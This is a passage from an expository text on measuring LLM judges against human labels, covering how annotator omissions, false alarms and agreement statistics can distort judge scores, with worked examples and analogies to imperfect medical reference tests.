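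Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, provide intervals for real judges. JudgeArena is open-source software for running LLM judges on several benchmarks. To compare judges, Lushtaku and colleagues used votes from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They selected the 20 models with the most comparisons and 100 random English prompts for each. They then computed each judge's kappa with the individual votes, and the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the 20 models and the human one. Some of the results, with 95% intervals, were:

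| Judge | Kappa | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | 0.75 (0.41 to 0.93) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) |

The Spearman intervals are much wider than the kappa intervals because they are based on a smaller sample. Lushtaku and colleagues resampled prompts for kappa but models for Spearman, and there were only 20 models. All the Spearman intervals overlap, including Skywork-Critic's. Within the Qwen3.5 family, kappa rises steadily with model size, while the smallest model has the highest Spearman correlation. A developer who picked a judge by its Spearman score would be relying largely on luck.

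The kappas are very low, partly because the votes are subjective. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 prompts themselves, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. They also note that Spearman correlations tend to be higher on other benchmarks than on theirs, because their 20 models are strong and close in ability. A judge's ranking correlation therefore depends on which systems the evaluator includes.

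### Two groups of annotators and the same ranking

Averaging can also hide disagreements between people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines whether a ranking of models changes if a different group of people supplies the labels. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so a group's majority label often depends on how the evaluator breaks ties. To avoid this, Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Jha did the same with the human votes for MT-Bench, where the groups were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts.

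| Dataset | Comparisons | Groups chose different labels | Groups chose opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref** | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| **MT-Bench** | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0 of 6 |

The disagreement over all comparisons is probably larger, since people are more likely to be unanimous on easy ones. Even so, both groups ranked the models identically in both datasets.

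A ranking can stay the same after a change of annotators because the models are far apart, even if the choice of annotators affects their scores. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them, and Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair that was 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but happened not to.

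Jha repeated the calculation with more models spread evenly over the same range. With ten models, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87% (86% if the 20% is not rounded). With 20 models, it is 99.97%.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Jha supports the calculation by noting that it gives 28% for six models, the same figure as resampling the real comparisons. But the calculation assumes the models are evenly spaced, and the real ones weren't. One real pair had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap can't be 28% under the same assumptions. Using all five real gaps gives about 61% if the swaps are independent. The match is therefore partly a coincidence, and the method may overstate how often rankings change. Jha's broader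 point still holds, since adding models to the same range leaves smaller gaps between them.

The averaging doesn't help an evaluator who uses single labels, including anyone who reports how often a judge agrees with people. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judge with the largest difference agreed with the crowdworkers on 53.8% of comparisons and with the experts on 46.9%. These figures leave out comparisons on which a judge changed its verdict when the two answers switched places. With those included, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

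### What machine translation adopted

WMT also runs a contest for the automatic metrics and LLM judges that score translations. Its organisers compare each metric with human ratings of both single translations and whole systems. They long measured agreement by correlation. In 2021 they adopted **pairwise accuracy**, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people do, for comparing systems.

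This limits the influence of a very bad system. In the example with five systems, the judge orders three of the six pairs among A to D correctly, or 50%. Including E adds four easy pairs and raises the figure to 70%, whereas Pearson rose to nearly 1. With 20 systems, one terrible system would be in only 19 of the 190 pairs.

Pairwise accuracy still treats a narrow lead like a wide one. If two systems are practically equal, a metric can lose a point for getting the order wrong when people could hardly tell them apart either. **Soft pairwise accuracy**, which WMT adopted in 2024, takes this uncertainty into account. It is the average over all pairs of systems of:

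1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Each p comes from a permutation test, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles which of the two systems each score belongs to, and counts how often the shuffled scores favour the first system at least as strongly as the real ones do. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means the second is, and a p near 0.5 means there is little difference between them.

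Suppose p is 0.45 for the human ratings and 0.55 for the metric. The two rank the systems in opposite orders, but only by a small margin. Ordinary pairwise accuracy scores the metric 0, while the soft version scores it 0.90. If p is 0.01 for the human ratings and 0.45 for the metric, the order is the same and ordinary accuracy scores the metric 1. The soft version scores it only 0.56 because the metric barely separates two systems that people separate clearly.

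For single translations, the main difficulty is ties, which are a minor problem at the system level because averages rarely tie. People often give two translations of the same sentence the same score, for example because both are flawless. A metric that computes scores to many decimal places almost never does. WMT's item-level measure therefore counts a pair as correct if the metric and the human ratings give the same order or both give a tie. So that metrics can produce ties, the organisers count score differences below a threshold as ties, and they choose the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* cites later research that found this calibration unreliable. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, instead uses Kendall's tau-b for segments, alongside soft pairwise accuracy for systems.

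Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level. The task covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems each. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) plan to score both levels again but have not yet announced the measures.

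The best metric at one level need not be the best at the other. In WMT25, strong LLM judges came top at ranking systems. On single segments, three older metrics beat them, including chrF, which simply counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and have no full explanation for it. In the WMT24 results that *PEAR* (2026) lists, the metric CometKiwi-XXL scored 85.4 on systems and 55.2 on segments, while its smaller version scored 73.3 and 54.7. The larger version was much better at ranking systems and hardly better on single segments. (The two levels use different formulas, so the drop from 85.4 to 55.2 isn't itself a measure of what averaging does.)

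### When omissions change the order

All of these measures treat the human ranking as correct. If annotators miss flaws, this can be harmless or very misleading, depending on whose flaws they miss. If the annotators raise no false alarms, then for each system:

share of outputs marked as flawed = true share × annotators' sensitivity

If annotators miss half of every system's flawed outputs, a system with flaws in 30% of its outputs appears to have them in 15%, and one with 20% appears to have 10%. Both rates are too low, but the systems are still ranked correctly. The ranking stays correct as long as annotators catch the same nonzero share of flawed outputs for every system.

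Now suppose that one system writes fluently, so that its mistakes are easy to read past, and another writes clumsily:

| System | Outputs with a flaw | Annotators catch | Human labels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| **Clumsy** | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The fluent system is worse, but it looks better under the human labels. A judge that finds every flaw and raises no false alarms reports flaw rates of 25% for the fluent system and 20% for the other, which ranks them correctly. This ranking counts as wrong when it is checked against the human labels.

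The clumsy system has 20/25, or 80%, as many flawed outputs as the fluent one, so the order reverses once the annotators' sensitivity on the fluent system falls below 80% of their sensitivity on the clumsy one. For example, if they catch 80% of the clumsy system's flawed outputs, the order reverses when they catch fewer than 64% of the fluent system's. A smaller difference in sensitivity is enough to reverse the order when the two systems are closer in quality.

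The judge and the annotators disagree on 15% of the fluent system's outputs and 4% of the clumsy system's. With equal numbers of outputs from each system, they agree on 90.5% of single outputs overall but rank the systems in opposite orders, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. An evaluator would have to calculate agreement separately for each system to notice the problem.

More data lowers the judge's score on this pair. With 100 outputs per system, neither the judge nor the annotators separate the two systems very clearly. If the observed rates match those in the example, a normal approximation gives the judge a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.3. With 1,000 outputs per system, the judge and the annotators both produce nearly certain rankings, but in opposite orders, so the judge's score falls to almost zero.

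Research on document retrieval offers some reassurance about rankings. Ellen Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), compared rankings of TREC systems based on relevance labels from different assessors. The assessors often disagreed about single documents, but the rankings remained very similar. (Researchers have since made the same kind of comparison with UMBRELA, an automated relevance judge.)

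Voorhees's result depends on the assessors' differences affecting all systems roughly equally. For example, a strict assessor accepts fewer documents and lowers every system's score. This condition is easier to meet in retrieval, because an assessor labels a document once and the label counts for every system that retrieved it. A summary or a chatbot answer usually comes from one system, so if that system's style leads annotators to overlook flaws, only that system benefits.

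Changing the assessor also reveals only errors that the assessors don't share, and this limit applies to Jha's comparison of crowdworkers and experts too. In the example above, a second group of annotators that also caught 40% of the fluent system's flaws and 80% of the clumsy system's would rank the two systems in the same wrong order.

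## How annotators come to leave flaws unmarked

The example of the fluent and the clumsy system used invented figures, in which annotators missed far more of one system's flaws than of the other's. Real annotators also miss some flaws more often than others. They may read past a flaw, fail to recognise it, not have been told to look for it, or never see the passage that contains it.

### Long texts and small details

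An annotator checking a summary for invented facts has to compare every statement with the source. If the source is a 40-page medical record, she will be tempted to skim.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers whether responses from several language models contained each of ten kinds of error. Workers who saw the same responses agreed closely on whether the model had refused to answer (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement). They agreed less on whether it had got a fact wrong (0.64), which takes more work to check than a refusal.

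Experts overlook details too. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues had specialists read 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and record how each paper's dataset was made. A second specialist reviewed and corrected the answers. Winata and colleagues then re-examined 100 of these annotations using outputs from the language model GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26% were still wrong. They report that annotators often overlooked fine details, but many of the errors were misclassifications, such as recording human-written labels as model-generated.

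The 26% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way because the sample is small. The model's outputs may also have swayed the people who did the re-check, and mistakes that the model shared with the annotators could easily have stayed hidden. (TREC assessors who checked whether cited passages supported a system's statements had lapses in reading as well.)

### Missing expertise

An annotator without medical training can see that "twice daily" contradicts "once daily", but will not notice that a summary leaves out the one blood test that rules out the prescribed drug.

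In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) had three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check each of 400 texts for consistency with a source. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.07. Two experts also labeled 222 texts and agreed 75.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. After the experts discussed their differences, kappa rose to 0.85.

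The workers had passed only minimal screening, and those who had labelled more texts did better. A kappa near zero also doesn't show whether the workers missed inconsistencies, reported ones that weren't there, or both.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a response's tone affects which errors people notice. They added instructions to the models' prompts, hidden from the annotators, to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a response actually contains, they checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves and used their own labels as an estimate of the truth.

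The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors did. This gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without any added instruction, while the authors found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. If the authors were right, the crowdworkers' labels put the cautious and uninstructed responses in the wrong order, much as in the invented example of the two systems.

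The gap probably understates how many errors the crowdworkers missed, because their false alarms partly offset the misses. If they missed the errors in 15% of responses and wrongly marked another 5%, the two rates would differ by only 10 points. However, the authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023, so the effect may be a different size now.

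This is evidence about confidence more than about good writing in general. When Hosking and colleagues asked for complex, technical language instead, the crowdworkers' estimate of factual errors didn't change significantly. Smooth prose probably also makes errors easier to miss, but this experiment doesn't show that.

### Flaws that the instructions leave out

If the guidelines list wrong doses and invented diagnoses but not missing allergies, an annotator may leave a missing allergy unmarked even if she notices it. The problem is greater when the guidelines list no flaws and call only for an overall score.

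Hosking and colleagues also had one group of crowdworkers rate responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group mark specific errors in the same responses. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect.

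The raters may have missed these errors, or noticed them and cared more about other things. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also understate the effect of factual errors, because the crowdworkers who labeled those errors missed some of them. Either way, a developer can't tell from the overall scores alone which responses contain false statements.

### Material that nobody read

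Even a careful expert with good instructions can't mark a flaw in a passage she never receives. TREC's collections have the same kind of gap, because assessors don't read every document. In TREC's method, called **pooling**, the organisers merge the top of each system's list, often the first 100 documents per search topic, into one pool for the assessor. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

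Suppose three systems return documents 1 to 5 between them, and an assessor reads all five. A later system returns documents 2, 6 and 7, all of which are relevant. It gets credit only for document 2, because nobody has read the other two. Pooling is least fair to a system that searches in a new way, because its best finds are likely to be documents the earlier systems ranked low.

People who evaluate language models create similar gaps when they give annotators an excerpt from a long record or ask them to review only the outputs a judge has marked. In the second case, no person sees the flaws the judge missed.

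### "No flaw" and no answer

Suppose a dataset lists the flawed phrases in each summary. If a sentence has no entry, the annotator may have read it and found it correct, read it and missed a mistake, or never read it. Most datasets record these three cases the same way, so anyone who calculates agreement from them treats every missing mark as a human judgement that the sentence is correct.

TREC's files give a score of 0 to documents that an assessor read and rejected, and they leave out documents that nobody read. But the usual scoring treats the two alike.

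Incidents1M, a collection of over a million disaster photographs, also has explicit negative labels, because its makers asked crowdworkers yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture shows a fire. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) had two models write captions for 100,000 of the pictures. A judge that saw only the captions then checked them against the human labels. With 43 categories, 100,000 pictures could have 4.3 million labels, but the comparison used only 173,179, or about 4%. Reading the other 96% as "no" would be a serious mistake.

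Explicit answers can be wrong too. Giano and colleagues looked at some of the disagreements by hand and found pictures of bicycle accidents where the captions correctly described the accident but the human labels omitted it. The comparison had counted these captions as false alarms. They give no omission rate and call the share of such cases "non-quantifiable", so their examples show that omissions occur but not how often.

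An annotation form can at least require an answer for every item and offer "not checked" as an option. This would also help an evaluator who uses Krippendorff's alpha, which can leave out missing labels only if the file records them as missing.

### How combining annotators changes omission

Evaluators often use several annotators to make labels more reliable, but how many flaws go unmarked depends on how they combine the answers. Suppose each annotator catches 60% of flaws, independently of the others. If two annotators must both mark a flaw for it to count, it is caught with probability 0.6² = 0.36. If a mark from either one is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For a majority of three, it is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

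For 200 summaries, 40 of which have a flaw, the expected results are:

| Rule for counting a flaw | Share of flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One annotator marks it** | 60% | 16 | 16 |
| **Both of two mark it** | 36% | 26 | 2 |
| **Two of three mark it** | 65% | 14 | 4 |
| **Either of two marks it** | 84% | 6 | 30 |

Requiring both annotators to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most flaws. Accepting either annotator's mark catches most flaws, but nearly half of the marks are then false alarms. A majority of three makes the fewest mistakes overall here, though it catches only slightly more flaws than a single annotator does.

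The name "strict" can refer to opposite rules. *Tiny Moves* calls its human labels a "strict" consensus because both experts have to flag an error. Nahum and colleagues use "strict" for one of their rules, under which a text counts as inconsistent if any one worker says so.

The choice can matter even in a small check. *Tiny Moves* had two experts and a judge decide whether known errors remained in 20 descriptions of biological processes that a model had tried to repair. Krippendorff's alpha was 1.000 between the judge and the second expert, so they always agreed. It was 0.900 between the first expert and each of the others. With 20 yes-or-no items, this means the first expert disagreed with them on exactly one item, since two disagreements would lower alpha to about 0.8 at best.

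The judge's alpha with the strict consensus was also 0.900, so the consensus differed from the judge on that one item. This is possible only if the judge and the second expert flagged an error that the first expert didn't. The strict rule therefore counted the judge's flag as a false alarm, even though the second expert had independently flagged the same error. If either expert's flag had been enough, the judge would have matched the human labels on all 20 items. The published figures don't show which expert was right.

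A majority vote can also make omissions worse. If each annotator catches less than half of the flaws, a majority of three catches even fewer. In the example of the two systems, 25% of the fluent system's outputs and 20% of the clumsy one's are flawed. One annotator catches 40% of the fluent system's flawed outputs and 80% of the clumsy one's, so the labels show flaw rates of 10% and 16%. A majority of three independent annotators would catch 35% and 90%, and the labels would show rates of 8.8% and 17.9%. The extra annotators therefore make the wrong ranking look more certain.

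Real annotators' mistakes are rarely independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose each annotator catches 90% of the easy half of flaws and 30% of the hard half. The average catch rate is still 60%. Requiring two annotators to both mark a flaw catches 45% of flaws, and requiring a majority of three catches 59%. Accepting a mark from either of two catches 75%, so a second annotator adds less than if the two annotators' mistakes were independent.

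Evaluators can avoid part of the trade-off by separating the search for possible flaws from the decision about each one. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues did this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which relabelled four well-known image collections used to test object-detection programs. Annotators first spent three rounds marking anything that might be an object, with the earlier marks visible so that they could add what was missing. Other annotators then drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people judged what it was. The first stage keeps omissions low, and the later vote can remove false alarms. But an object that nobody marks in the first stage never reaches the vote, just as assessors never see a document outside a TREC pool.

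### Measured error rates

Penquitt and colleagues also provide some of the clearest measurements of how often annotators miss objects. Experts searched 600 randomly chosen pictures from each collection (500 for Cityscapes) for visible objects missing from the original or new labels.

| Collection | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels | Increase in labelled objects |
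|---|---|---|---|
| **Cityscapes** | 11.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| **COCO** | 13.1% | 6.1% | 40.0% |
| **Pascal VOC** | 18.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| **KITTI** | 41.5% | 11.6% | 60.0% |

Only one expert searched each picture, so these rates don't include objects that the expert missed too. The KITTI figure needs more caution because the experts counted unlabelled objects as missing even in regions that KITTI's makers had set aside as "don't care". Many of these omissions follow from that convention, so it would be unfair to call them mistakes.

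The figures for COCO are hard to reconcile. If the share of missing objects fell from 13.1% to 6.1%, the number of labelled objects should have risen by about 8%, but the reported rise is 40%. The new labels also cover objects that COCO had marked only as a group, which may explain much of the difference. So an omission rate depends a good deal on what the evaluator counts.

Most of the objects that annotators missed were small, partly hidden or crowded together. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing boxes but only 254 objects with the wrong class. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with a fairly certain class, the number of missing boxes fell to 2,685. Marking every flawed phrase in a long text is similar to marking every object in a picture, though omission rates for pictures don't transfer directly to text.

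Nahum and colleagues measured label errors in four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They had a group of language models relabel 160 items from each dataset. Two of the researchers then labelled the items on which the models contradicted the original label, without seeing either label, and discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Material | Models contradicted the label | Original label was wrong |
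|---|---|---|---|
| **MNBM** | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| **BEGIN** | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| **VitaminC** | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| **PAWS** | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In counts, the models contradicted 182 labels, and the experts found 84 of them (46%) wrong. Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label wherever the models agreed with it. As with pooling, nobody checked those labels, so any error that the annotators and the models shared remained in the corrected labels. The true error rates could therefore be higher.

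These rates also include the annotators' false alarms, so they are not omission rates. In Nahum and colleagues' example, the text says that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016. The source confirms this, but the original label was "inconsistent". Only 17 of the 160 MNBM items (10.6%) were labeled "consistent", assuming that this share refers to the original labels. Omissions can only be among those 17, so at least 10 of the 27 label errors in MNBM were false alarms.

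### Annotators who mark too much

In some tasks, annotators' false alarms may be a larger problem than the flaws they miss. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short, model-written descriptions of a hotel's attractions. They paid 124 crowdworkers to mark any phrase that the hotel's full description didn't support. Experts then examined 60 of the marked phrases, 20 for each of three kinds of error, and found that 32 contained no error. A judge that correctly left those phrases unmarked would appear to have missed 32 flaws.

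The crowdworkers had passed a screening, and Schmidtová and colleagues had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed both. The bonus may even have encouraged people to mark too much, since at least one check was a text with an obvious error.

False alarms were more common when the hotel's full description was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. Haste can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. A worker who stops reading before the last page will miss a contradiction there, and will also mark a true statement as unsupported if its only support is on that page.

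A bad overall impression can also lead annotators to report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses were no less factually accurate than the others, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in them.

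The hotel experts examined only phrases that workers had marked, so their review can't show how many real errors the workers missed, and there may be many. Two separate groups of workers labelled the hotel texts, and only about 28 to 38% of what one group marked overlapped with the other's marks. Some of the differences may be reasonable, since people can disagree about whether a flattering phrase is misleading. To measure both wrong marks and missed errors, an evaluator would also have to pay experts to reread a sample of the unmarked text, or test the annotators on planted errors.

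## What missing labels do to a judge's measured score

When annotators miss flaws, a judge's apparent score can be far below its true score, or far above it. An invented example shows both. A system has written 1,000 summaries, of which 200 are flawed. The annotators mark 120 of these 200 and nothing else, so their sensitivity is 60% and their specificity is 100%. Four judges label the same summaries:

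- **Judge A** marks exactly the 200 flawed summaries.
- **Judge B** gives the same labels as the annotators.
- **Judge C** also finds 60% of the flaws and raises no false alarms, but it is no more likely to find a flaw that the annotators found than one they missed.
- **Judge D** marks the annotators' 120 summaries and 80 flawless ones.

### Apparent and true scores

Judge C marks 72 of the 120 flaws that the annotators found and 48 of the 80 that they missed, which is 60% of each. The counts for the other judges follow directly from their descriptions:

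| | Both mark | Only judge marks | Only annotators mark | Neither marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 120 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| **B** | 120 | 0 | 0 | 880 |
| **C** | 72 | 48 | 48 | 832 |
| **D** | 120 | 80 | 0 | 800 |

Judge A marked 200 of the 1,000 summaries. The annotators marked 120 of those 200 and no others, so the judge's apparent precision is 120/200, or 0.60, and its apparent recall is 1.00. The judge and the annotators agree on 920 summaries. Since the judge marked 20% and the annotators 12%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.728, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) = 0.71.

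Judge C and the annotators each mark 12% of the summaries, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789. They agree on 904 of the 1,000 summaries, so kappa is (0.904 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.55.

Of judge D's 200 marks, 120 are correct, so its true precision is 0.60. It finds 120 of the 200 flaws, so its true recall is also 0.60.

| | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent kappa | True precision | True recall | True kappa |
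|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **C** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **D** | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Apparent kappa ranks judge B first, although B misses 80 flaws. It also gives the perfect judge, A, the same value as D, the worst of the four.

### A perfect judge and a poor one with the same table

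Every agreement measure described so far uses only the four counts. These are the same for A and D, so no coefficient computed from them can distinguish the two judges. Labelling more summaries wouldn't help, because the counts would grow in the same proportions.

The apparent precision is the product of two numbers:

apparent precision = true precision × (share of the judge's correct marks that the annotators also made)

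For judge A this is 1.00 × 0.60, and for judge D it is 0.60 × 1.00. The evaluator sees only the product.

Doctors have the same problem with tests for acute kidney injury. They usually diagnose it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, and researchers have compared newer blood and urine markers against it. But creatinine can stay normal while the kidneys are failing. *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* points out that a raised marker with normal creatinine may mean either a real injury that creatinine missed or a false alarm. To find out which, a doctor needs other evidence about the patient, just as an evaluator has to reread the 80 disputed summaries.

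### The reward for repeating the annotators' omissions

Judges B and C are equally good, since each finds 120 flaws and raises no false alarms. B's apparent kappa is 1.00 and C's is 0.55 only because B misses the same flaws as the annotators, while C misses different ones.

This matters most when developers use the human labels to improve a judge. Suppose they start with judge A and see 80 apparent false alarms. They rewrite its instructions until it stops marking those summaries, and its apparent kappa rises from 0.71 to 1.00. But they have actually turned a perfect judge into judge B, which misses 40% of the flaws. Holding back some labelled items for a final test wouldn't reveal this if the annotators overlooked the same kinds of flaw in those items.

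Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, work out when agreement with annotators at least doesn't exaggerate a model's accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, their condition is that the model gives the right answer on more than half of the items that the annotators get wrong. The reason is easy to see if q is the share of the annotators' mistakes on which the judge is right:

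true accuracy = agreement + (share of items the annotators get wrong) × (2q − 1)

The annotators here get 8% of the summaries wrong. Judge A is right on all of those, so its true accuracy is 92% + 8% = 100%. Judge C is right on 60% of them, so its true accuracy is 90.4% + 1.6% = 92%. Judges B and D are right on none of them, so their true accuracy is 8 points below their agreement, at 92% and 84%.

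Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the average annotator's accuracy. With many annotators, it is roughly the square root of how often they agree with one another. If they agree on 81% of items, the average annotator is right at most 90% of the time, and a model that matches their combined labels on 93% would be more accurate. The researchers conclude from this that several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another probably outperform the average annotator. The argument depends on the condition about q, though, which nobody can check from the annotators' labels alone. A judge trained on people's labels may well have learned to make the same oversights.

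### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. They call the test that supplies the accepted answer the **reference standard**, and it is often imperfect. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues sorted the methods for evaluating a new test without a reliable reference into four main groups. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, errors in the reference can generally make a new test's sensitivity and specificity look better or worse. The direction depends on whether the test and the reference tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients.

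Doctors usually confirm typhoid by growing the bacteria from a blood sample. This blood culture is closely parallel to annotators who miss flaws but raise no false alarms, because it practically never gives a false positive but catches only about half of the cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) work through an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%.

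If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 1,000 patients give these results:

- **Sensitivity.** Of the 200 patients with typhoid, blood culture finds 100. The new test finds 80 of those, so its apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct.
- **Specificity.** Culture is negative for the other 900 patients, 100 of whom do have typhoid. The new test is negative for 20 of these 100 and for 720 of the 800 healthy patients. Its apparent specificity is 740/900, or 82.2%, instead of 90%.

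Storey and colleagues also consider tests whose errors are related. In the extreme case, the new test finds all 100 patients whom culture finds, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is still 80%.

Their analysis of published studies suggests that cases missed by the reference lower the apparent specificity of real tests too. Measured against bone marrow culture, blood culture had a specificity of only 75%, with a very wide 95% interval of 35% to 94%. If blood culture gives no false positives, all of its apparent false alarms were infections that bone marrow culture missed. Sixteen comparisons of DNA-based tests with blood culture gave a specificity of 87%. In the example above, a perfect test would appear to have a specificity of only 800/900, or 89%. Because typhoid was more common in some studies than in others, the DNA tests may raise few false alarms or quite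 a lot.

Using an imperfect reference to compare two tests is often safer than using it to measure one. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the bias in the difference between two tests was usually fairly small. It became large when only one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors. Judges B and C are such a pair. By the same reasoning, a developer can probably trust a comparison between two versions of a judge that share most of their errors more than one between a judge tuned on the human labels and a judge that has never seen them.

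In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) apply the medical reasoning to LLM judges. They show that you can recover a judge's true error rates from its apparent ones if you know the annotator's error rates and if the judge's and annotator's errors are unrelated once the truth about an item is fixed. Judge C meets this second condition, called conditional independence, but Judge B doesn't. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the correction methods it tested performed poorly when the two tests' errors were related.

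### When flaws are rare

If annotators only omit flaws, a perfect judge's apparent recall is always 100%, however common the flaws are. Its apparent precision also stays the same, at 60% if the annotators catch 60% of flaws. The result is different if the annotators raise even a few false alarms. Suppose they still catch 60% of the flaws but also mark 2% of the flawless summaries. A perfect judge would then get these scores:

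| Share of summaries with a flaw | Agreement | Apparent specificity | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 79% | 71% | 60% | 97% | 0.58 |
| **20%** | 90% | 91% | 60% | 88% | 0.66 |
| **2%** | 97% | 99% | 60% | 38% | 0.45 |

When half of the summaries are flawed, the annotators' omissions distort the judge's score most. Many of the summaries they left unmarked have real flaws, and the judge's measured specificity falls when it marks them. When only 2% are flawed, the annotators' false alarms matter more. Among 1,000 summaries, the annotators mark 12 of the 20 flawed ones and about 20 of the 980 flawless ones. The perfect judge marks only 12 of these 32, so it appears to have missed most of the flaws. Yet its agreement with the annotators rises from 79% when half of the summaries are flawed to 97% when 2% are.

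*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports a similar pattern for medical tests whose results depend on experts' interpretation. Without a correction, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity were both too low. The size of the error depended on how common the abnormality was and on how well the experts agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

This makes it risky to fix omissions by accepting more marks. Storey and colleagues recommend that typhoid researchers agree on a combined reference standard. In their example, a patient counts as infected if she has a fever and tests positive on either blood culture or another test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Compared with culture alone, the combination raises sensitivity from 50% to 74% but lowers specificity from 100% to 88%.

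With 1,000 patients, the combined standard would label 148 infected and 96 healthy people as having typhoid. If all errors are unrelated, the new test would be positive for about 128 of these 244, so its sensitivity would appear to be 52%, although its true sensitivity is 80% and culture alone gave the right figure. Storey and colleagues note that combining tests this way works when each test is highly specific. Similarly, an evaluator who counts a flaw whenever any one annotator marks it needs each annotator to rarely mark flaws that aren't there.

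### Random error in graded scores

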